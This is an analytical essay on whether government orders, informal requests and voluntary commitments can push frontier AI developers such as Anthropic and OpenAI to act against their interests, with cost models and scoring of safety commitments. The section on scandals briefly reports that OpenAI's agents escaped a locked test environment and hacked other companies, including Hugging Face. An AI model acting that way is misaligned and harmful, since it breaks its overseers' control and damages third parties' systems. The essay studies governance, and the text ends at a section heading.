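# How far government pressure and voluntary commitments can make frontier AI developers act against their own interests

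## What counts as forcing a developer to act against its interests?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have cited safety and security in seeking published documents, tests before release, delays and, in 2026, the withdrawal of products already on sale. The companies have also made promises of their own, usually with a government watching. A developer that does what officials ask has not necessarily yielded to them, because it may have already wanted to do it.

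### What developers want

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A US company that does this must tell investors what could hurt its business. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of such warnings in a filing of roughly 300. Lawyers draft these pages partly to prevent lawsuits, so the warnings are better evidence of what could damage the company than of what its managers care about. Much of the list would also apply to any of its rivals.

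Money matters a great deal to Anthropic, if only because of what it has already promised to spend. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Speed relative to rivals also matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company expects to lose to competitors if it fails at that.

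Developers also want to decide what they release, when and to whom. They want to keep secrets, above all a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run. And they want to avoid paying for harm their models do. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Those wants mostly give a developer reason to resist outside control. But a developer also wants a good reputation among customers, recruits and officials, and it does not want its product to cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that has their own reasons to test and safeguard a model, whatever governments think. Some demands therefore hardly conflict with a developer's interests and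 others conflict severely, depending on which interests they affect.

### Three routes

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a developer to make and that it can withdraw. The standard example is the set of promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. These included promises to have their models attacked in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share safety findings with one another and to protect their model weights. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noted that the text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore keep every promise and still release a model in which red-teaming had found alarming behaviour.

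An informal request is one that a government makes without a legal order. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to such a process as a long-term default, but said it was complying because this was the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. The wider release came on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it followed "many changes" and a back and forth with the administration.

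A binding order is an instruction that a developer must follow or face a legal penalty. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It backed the order with a threat of criminal charges, according to *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

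These routes overlap in practice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, points out that officials negotiated the 2023 promises with the companies' executives. The promises therefore followed a request of some kind. News of the request to OpenAI came thirteen days after the order to Anthropic, so OpenAI's executives had just seen what the government could do to a developer.

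### Would it have done so anyway?

In each of these cases, the test is whether the developer would have done the same thing without the demand. If it would have, its compliance is not evidence of leverage, which is the ability to make refusing worse for a developer than complying.

Political scientists met this problem when studying treaties. By the 1990s, some scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place,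 and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

States seldom put effort into negotiating treaties that they expect to keep breaking. Downs and colleagues therefore measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. High compliance with shallow agreements is very weak evidence of how states would behave under deep ones.

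AI developers design their own voluntary commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them alone, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. A perfect record of keeping them is therefore especially hard to interpret, since it could reflect integrity or commitments that were easy to keep.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the demand. For treaties, Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes for that missing evidence, the state of affairs when the parties signed and the trend before that. The first works well for Fable 5. The model was on sale when the government's letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. Anthropic announced the withdrawal the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), while disputing the reasons for it. It is hard to think of another explanation for the withdrawal.

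OpenAI's delay is much harder to interpret, because GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market and there was no status quo to compare with. Altman told staff that the company was staggering the release because the government had asked it to, according to The Information. But Anthropic had similarly shared Mythos only with selected partners in April, and OpenAI's own announcement also attributed the "phased release" to the model's jump in capability and to uncertainty about how people might use it. Both explanations may be true. Thirteen days passed between the limited preview and the general release, and an outsider cannot tell how many of them OpenAI would have taken on its own.

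Companies' own statements are limited evidence of whether they acted against their interests. A developer that gives way has a reason to sound reluctant, so that officials hesitate to ask again, and one that was going to act anyway may prefer to present the act as a concession. Conduct can be just as hard to interpret. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the first systematic scoring of those promises, gave sixteen signatories marks between 13.3% and 83.3% and found performance particularly weak on securing model weights. This is surprising, since every developer has a selfish interest in protecting its weights from theft, but a low mark may reflect either weak security or a failure to disclose strong security. The high scorers tended to be early signatories, which may be because the companies keenest on these practices signed first or because the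 others had had less time.

### When a developer complies

Suppose that a demand does run against what a developer wants. The developer will comply when

C < p × S + R

Here C is what the developer loses by complying, in revenue, time and control, minus anything it gains. The probability p is the developer's own estimate of how likely it is to be sanctioned for refusing. S is the size of that sanction, whether a fine, a lost contract, a ban on sales or a prosecution. R is the reputation and goodwill the developer loses by refusing, even if no sanction follows.

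Suppose compliance would cost a developer $300 million and the fine for refusing is $1 billion. The developer also expects to lose $50 million in goodwill if it refuses. If it sees a 10% chance of being fined, the expected cost of refusing is $150 million, so it refuses. If it sees a 30% chance, the expected cost is $350 million, so it complies. Its decision changes because it takes the threat more seriously, even though the fine is the same.

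Downs and colleagues reach the same rule for treaties. A punishment works if it hurts the violator at least as much as the violation would benefit it, regardless of how much the violation harms everyone else. A fine far larger than the public damage can therefore still be too small if the developer would gain more than the fine by ignoring the demand.

They also show why deeper demands need heavier sanctions. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty, and each punishes cheating by suspending the treaty for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even a permanent end to cooperation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. That ceiling applies when the parties can punish each other only by withdrawing cooperation,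 so it does not apply to a government that can prosecute. It fits promises among rival developers better, since a developer's main recourse when another breaks its promise is to stop keeping its own.

The three routes depend on different parts of the condition. A binding order makes p high, and S may include penalties on individuals, which revenue cannot offset. With an informal request, p is the chance that officials will follow up with an order, and R includes the goodwill of a government that the developer will have to deal with again over its next model. OpenAI said it accepted because it expected cooperation to get GPT-5.6 to the public sooner, which fits this well.

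A voluntary commitment leaves mostly R, with some threat of law in the background. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that backsliding can provoke public outrage and government action, as long as people are paying attention. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent also often look at what similar companies do, so a promise that becomes common practice can become the standard a judge applies to all of them.

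R is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and it can be negative. After employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. Turning down military work won it goodwill among its staff. It has since dropped the pledge, citing competition and geopolitics, as Wildeford recounts. Anthropic, by contrast, told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could damage its reputation and put off customers however the courts rule. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

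C also changes, because it depends on what rivals do. A month's delay costs a developer far more when its competitors keep selling than when the same restraint binds them too. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies might be better off moving carefully, but each gains by cutting corners while the others hold back. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises unilaterally, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A government that can bind every developer at once may therefore need a smaller sanction for each.

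The condition assumes that developers calculate whether to comply, but sometimes they fail to comply without choosing to. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticised attributed most treaty violations to vague wording and lack of capacity. Some broken AI promises probably have the same causes. For example, a company that decides to protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service may still be unable to do so.

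### Who decides, on both sides

"The developer" in that condition is a simplification, because the people inside a company want different things and stand to lose different things. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated mission. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. The co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and employees have a class of shares that carries votes on only a few questions. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

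Outside investors gained a larger place in November, when Anthropic priced its first public share offering at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026; Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). A shareholder loses money when a model goes off sale, but a safety researcher at the same company may be glad of the delay, and an executive may worry mainly about being prosecuted. The effect of a sanction therefore depends on whom it hits, and a modest penalty on the people who make the decision can have more effect than a large one spread across the shareholders.

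Governments are no more unified. In the European Union the main counterpart is the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. In the United Kingdom it is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose AI Security Institute tests models. In the United States, Congress and the states write laws, the Commerce Department controls exports, the Pentagon buys AI, and several White House offices make requests. They do not always agree. Axios reported that infighting over how strict and how mandatory pre-release testing should be held up a presidential order on AI security for weeks in 2026. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, then criticised limits on access to the most advanced models as a departure from Trump's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). This makes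 p hard for a developer to estimate, because a developer that has satisfied one office may still face demands from another. Before GPT-5.6 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

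## Which demands cost developers little, and which cost them most?

In the condition for compliance, C is what a developer loses by doing what a government wants. It ranges from a few people's salaries, if the government wants a published safety document, to the whole company, if it wants public ownership.

A weak demand does a developer little harm or partly serves its interests. A strong demand takes away substantial revenue, speed relative to rivals, or control over the company's own decisions. Demands in between are ones a developer would rather avoid but can live with. The table runs from weakest to strongest, assuming that each demand applies to only one developer, in an ordinary month with no scandal. The order within each group is rough.

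| Strength | Demand | What the developer mainly loses | What would change the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Publishing a safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does on finding them) | Staff time | Higher if a court can enforce the text |
| Weak | Internal adversarial testing | Staff time | Higher if bad results must stop a release |
| Weak | Bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) | Prize money | Changes little |
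| Weak | Basic security | Money, some convenience | Rises steeply at higher levels |
| Middle | Incident reporting | Secrecy, reputation | Higher if people suing the company can use the reports |
| Middle | Whistleblower protection | Control over what leaves the company | Higher if staff can go straight to a regulator |
| Middle | Pre-release testing by outsiders | Time, secrecy | Higher if the tester can block the release |
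| Middle | Auditors with staff-like access | Secrecy, room to bend its own rules | Lower if rivals have them too |
| Middle | A staged release or a delay of weeks | Early sales | Lower if rivals wait too |
| Strong | Withdrawing a model on sale | Revenue, customers' trust | Lower if the company has a good substitute |
| Strong | Pausing training | Speed | Much lower if rivals pause too |
| Strong | Limiting the use of models to build their successors | Speed, with the loss growing over time | Lower if the limit is vague |
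| Strong | Capping computing power | Speed and sales | Lower if the cap binds rivals |
| Strong | Broad liability for harm | Sums with no upper limit | Lower if insurers will cover it |
| Strong | Giving up a say over how customers use its models | Control, reputation | Depends on the customer |
| Strong | Public ownership | Control over everything | Compensation covers the money only |

### What makes a demand expensive

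Demands on developers differ in how soon they cause losses, as well as in how large the losses are. Anthropic would lose about $180 million a day if it had nothing on sale, based on the revenue Mowshowitz gives for its third quarter of 2026. Withdrawing one major product would also reduce revenue immediately, though by less than that if customers can switch to another of the company's models. During a training pause, existing products keep selling, and the loss comes later, when rivals release better ones.

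A cap on computing power would reduce revenue and slow development. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes chips as the most important ingredient in developing AI and notes that the company needs them to serve customers as well as to train models. Limits on using models to build their successors would mainly slow development. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Under such limits, a company in that position would have to replace most of its programming labour or do without it.

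Judging demands by their financial cost alone would rank some of them too low. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, giving way would presumably have kept a paying customer. Public ownership could also cost shareholders little if the government paid a fair price, but the founders would no longer make any of the decisions they set up the company to make. I rank both demands as strong because they transfer control.

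The demands in the middle of the table also differ from those at the bottom in how much control the developer keeps. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to let staff report breaches anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic investigates internal reports itself, so allowing them is a small concession. If a law let the same employees go to a regulator, the regulator would decide what happens next. Similarly, an outside tester who only writes a report takes some of the developer's time and sees some confidential information, whereas one with a veto takes over the release decision.

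Demands differ in how long they burden a developer. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, so publishing one does not bind a company for long. A staged release restricts a developer only until everyone has access. But a developer cannot take back a leaked secret, and it may face claims over a model years after releasing it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that insurers could price such risks, because they have little historical data.

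The burden of a promise depends partly on whether outsiders can check compliance. A promise that nobody can check can put an honest developer at a large disadvantage, because it keeps its word while rivals may be cheating, whereas a dishonest developer gives up nothing by making it. Accepting auditors with staff-like access is a small burden in itself, but it makes a company's other promises riskier to break. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes such auditors as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

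Limits on using models to build their successors are much harder to check. Lorica asks whether they would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear definition, a ban might prohibit very little. A developer could comply on paper while giving up almost nothing, and the demand would belong with the weak ones at the top of the table.

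### Why security appears at both ends

Developers have their own reasons to protect model weights, which are their most valuable property. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, considers security for training systems the least controversial of the current proposals and calls much of it basic hygiene.

The highest levels of security would probably hinder a developer's own research. Anthropic's framework recommends that a developer whose models can automate AI research should have protection roughly at SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, to stop even well-resourced attackers. The developer would also need controls that prevent its own chief executive and its most privileged engineers from bypassing the rules on using the models. Under such controls, researchers would probably have to wait for permissions and work without some tools and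 some of their colleagues' results.

For RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They rate government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but expect them to burden industry most. They rate self-regulation lowest for security and likely compliance, and expect it to burden industry least. They warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. Because these judgements are drawn from other industries, they are better evidence of the trade-off's direction than of its size.

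A developer has reason to pay for security up to the value of what a thief could take from it. But a stolen model might also help someone build a biological weapon, and most of that harm would fall on other people. The public therefore wants more security than the developer would buy for itself. This gap may help explain the low scores on model weight security under the White House commitments.

Anthropic has committed to maintaining its existing protections whatever its rivals do, and to funding research into unconventional ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. But it includes SL4 only among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

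### A pause, alone and together

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether rivals share a delay. Suppose two developers of equal size are considering a two-month pause in training.

If two rival developers both pause, it costs each of them $1 billion in idle staff and computers. If only one pauses, it also loses $4 billion of business to the other, for a total of $5 billion.

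A pause also benefits both companies by giving them time to make their models safer, since a serious accident at either would hurt both. Suppose each company values the lower risk at $3 billion if both pause and at $1 billion if only one does. The table shows each company's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with neither pausing.

| | B pauses | B keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: +2, B: +2 | A: −4, B: +5 |
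| **A keeps training** | A: +5, B: −4 | A: 0, B: 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford describes, companies A and B would both rather pause together than both train. But if B pauses, A gets 5 by training and 2 by pausing. If B trains, A gets 0 by training and loses 4 by pausing. Each company does better by training whatever the other does, so neither pauses.

More generally, let k be the direct cost of a pause and m the business that moves to a rival that keeps training. Let b be the value to each company of the safety gained when both pause, and a the value when only one does. The dilemma exists when

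a + m > b − k > 0 > a − k − m

The middle part, b − k > 0, means each company gains more from a joint pause than it loses. The right-hand part means pausing alone is worse than not pausing. The left-hand part means a company does best by training while its rival pauses.

The problem is easier if less business moves. If m is only $0.5 billion, a company that trains while its rival pauses earns $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion it would earn if both paused. Each company would then pause if it were sure that the other would, so auditors who could confirm that both had paused might be enough, without any penalty.

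With the original numbers, a developer that has proof its rival has paused still gains $3 billion by training, so it needs to expect a penalty larger than that. If its rival is training, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion. Binding both companies therefore reduces the penalty a government needs, but not by much. A company can sincerely want a joint pause and still be strongly tempted to cheat on it.

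The dilemma also disappears if a joint pause would cost developers more than it is worth to them. A longer pause makes this more likely, because developers have to keep paying for their computers. Anthropic, with commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, might welcome a two-month pause but dread a two-year one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei favours slowing down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If other executives agree, developers face a prisoner's dilemma over modest delays, but do not want the long pause the public might ask for, even if their rivals pause too.

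Anthropic's conduct fits this picture fairly well. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The current framework still promises delays, but makes them conditional. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under those conditions, m in the notation above is close to zero.

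The other condition is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can also make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions, a burden its rivals have already accepted. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

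Real developers also have more than one rival, so American companies that all paused together could still lose ground to Chinese ones. According to a US Commerce Department analysis reported by Axios' *AI+ Government* in May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a two-month pause by every American company would use up a quarter of that lead.

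### What developers ask for

If the ranking is about right, developers should lobby for demands that cost them little or fall on others. They mostly do, and chip controls are the clearest example. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic campaigns for limits on Chinese developers' computing power, although a limit on its own would be among the demands that cost it most.

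A commentator in RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) draws the cynical conclusion that selling chips to China is bad for Anthropic but not for the country. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in restricting those sales, but that does not show that export controls are bad policy. Anthropic argues that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that companies in a very close race feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing. A two-month pause would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. Self-interest and concern about safety would both lead Anthropic to lobby for tighter controls, so we cannot infer its motive from the lobbying.

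Companies with different interests have taken different positions on chip export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed stronger controls in early 2025, and Microsoft argued that a Biden-era rule capping exports to roughly 150 countries went too far, according to Semafor. OpenAI told the administration in March 2025 that it supported "strict export controls" on China, but by October 2026 it had gone quiet on the issue, according to congressional aides and lobbyists cited in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). By then, Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI, and one lobbyist said that nobody wanted to challenge the president.

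Less than four weeks later, OpenAI was backing a push in Congress to restrict China's access to chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026). The sources for the October story were anonymous, so its explanation may be wrong. But the episode suggests that developers can change their view of even a favourite demand.

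OpenAI's other lobbying complicates the ranking. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and required pre-release evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Amodei had already called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It is unclear why developers would ask for these measures if they really hurt them.

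One reason for these requests is that a national law would also bind rivals, whereas the ranking assumes that one developer bears the cost alone. Asking for a law also costs a company nothing until Congress passes one. Even so, the requests suggest that outside testing is now among the less costly demands in the middle group, at least for the largest companies. OpenAI is not running a comparable campaign for public ownership.

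Employees have gone further than most companies have in their lobbying. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at leading AI companies published a joint statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), soon had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI capable of automating AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that work.

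Their explanation of why companies do not already slow down is essentially the two-player game. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These statements are evidence that people inside the companies see a joint slowdown as better than the race.

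The statement is weaker evidence about what the companies would accept. The signatories requested tools for slowing down rather than a slowdown itself, and signing required nothing of their employers. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the recent government restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 might be the reason. However, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

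John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Doing so would be a fairly easy way for developers to show that they meant it. They do have one good excuse for waiting, which is that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, as Amodei points out.

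A less charitable reading is that the leading company wants a slowdown to preserve its lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. A company in front may well lose less from a joint slowdown than one trying to catch up. But Karpf also notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, which is odd if the proposal served only Anthropic. Their approval would be stronger evidence against this reading if they had given something up by offering it.

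### When a scandal changes the price

The ranking assumes normal conditions, but 2026 has had few ordinary months. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, so the company met a strong demand without being ordered to. A fixed ranking may therefore be a mistake, because a scandal or a lawsuit can change what a developer wants.

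The objection is partly right. A scandal lowers C, because the developer has to fix the fault anyway. It also makes officials more likely to punish a refusal and customers more likely to resent it. The effect can spread to rivals. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing AI made little sense, and he gives the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind.

But a scandal mostly makes developers more willing to accept the demands that would fix the problem it exposed. After a model escapes, better containment and a short pause become attractive to its developer, but public ownership does not, and broad liability becomes more frightening because claims are now more likely. A lawsuit can make a developer resist even a weak demand. For example, a company that was willing to publish its test results may fight to keep them private once somebody can use them in court.

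The change may also be brief or partial. OpenAI paused only parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and it released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. Meanwhile, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". A company's pause to repair its own security failure is therefore poor evidence of what a government could have got it to do a month earlier.

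## How well have developers kept their voluntary commitments?

Since 2023, developers have made promises ranging from running bug bounties to not building dangerous models. Companies soon had to act on the less demanding promises, and they have kept them unevenly. The more demanding ones apply only if a model turns out to be dangerous, and several developers have loosened them in the meantime.

### The White House commitments

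*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the fullest check of the promises that the Biden administration announced in 2023. Sixteen companies signed: seven in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

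The average score was about 52%, between OpenAI's 83% and Apple's 13%. On weight security the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The full text also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right. With eleven companies at zero and none meeting more than two of the three indicators, the average cannot exceed 21%.)

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them. Silence is easiest to defend on weight security, because a detailed description of the protections helps attackers. Silence about bug bounties is harder to excuse, since a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. Yet eight companies scored zero on inviting outsiders to report flaws, and the average score was 34%.

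Some of the high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and so had nothing to watermark. Every company got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information because all of them belonged to a US government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Among the 30 indicators, the only safety disclosure that every company made was a report of what its models can do, which companies publish anyway to sell the models.

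The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group. The July group had two more months to act, but that probably explains little of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Company size may also matter. The six highest scorers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. Inflection, a much smaller company that also signed in July, scored 37%, the same as Palantir and Scale AI. Some later signatories largely did not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

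### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

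In the Seoul commitments, developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. This is one of the strongest demands a developer could accept on paper, but each company chooses its own thresholds, so the promise is only as strict as the company makes it. Outsiders also cannot easily tell when a model has crossed a threshold. UK parliamentarians have accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments on publishing safety information, which is much easier to check.

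The companies were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had done so. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which shows no framework at all for six of the others: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The count was still twelve in September 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026).

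Eight of the 20 signatories (40%) failed to keep a weak promise, probably because nobody punished them. Most of the eight are also well behind the frontier and get less attention, so they lose little reputation (R in the condition for compliance) by not complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published.

The safety frameworks developers published often commit them to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

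That is a harsh standard for a young industry, and the researchers concede that the low scores may be natural. But they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. The gap between this best-practice score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. A company can improve its governance at any time without a scientific breakthrough, for example by appointing an executive responsible for risk or involving its internal auditors, but seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

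All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would have the final say. A company that says it may consider a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Downs and colleagues' warning about shallow treaties applies here, because even perfect compliance with such a framework would be almost no evidence that it had changed what the company did.

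### How the promises change

Companies can also rewrite a framework whenever they choose. Zhu collected every retrievable public version, compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers, and classified 710 commitments as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A change counted as material if it altered how a commitment binds the company, for example by narrowing what it covers, raising the threshold that triggers it or turning "must" into "may". Zhu then checked whether a reader would have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision, usually a changelog or an announcement.

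Companies published an account of what they had changed for eight of the twelve revisions. xAI published none for its four. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these, the account did not specify what had changed and in which direction: it mentioned some only in general terms, and 30% of the 392 not at all. Companies also replaced a file without changing its version label nine times, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

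Of the existing promises that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure leaves out the 173 new promises companies added. When those are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. A count of promises cannot show whether the frameworks became weaker overall. For example, a company that replaces a pledge to pause with two pledges to publish reports has more promises than before but gives up less.

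Companies were also less clear about changes that weakened their commitments. In their accounts of the changes, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But they omitted similar shares entirely, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Companies apparently often mention the subject of a weakened commitment without saying that they weakened it.

The coding has weaknesses. Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, did the first round and most of the checking, and no human besides Zhu coded the changes. The models often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, but agreed much better about whether the change weakened a commitment. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty cases and put the share of weakenings at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in Zhu's codes.

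Several of the promises that developers weakened had contained specific numbers. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as AI substantially speeding up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It dropped the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI replaced a numerical limit on its models' dishonesty with general criteria for acceptable risk. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. Other promises were weakened without a change to a number. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but made this discretionary and didn't mention the change in a twelve-item changelog. Meta openly changed its rule for models with a high risk of enabling a catastrophe from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

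### Anthropic's promise to pause

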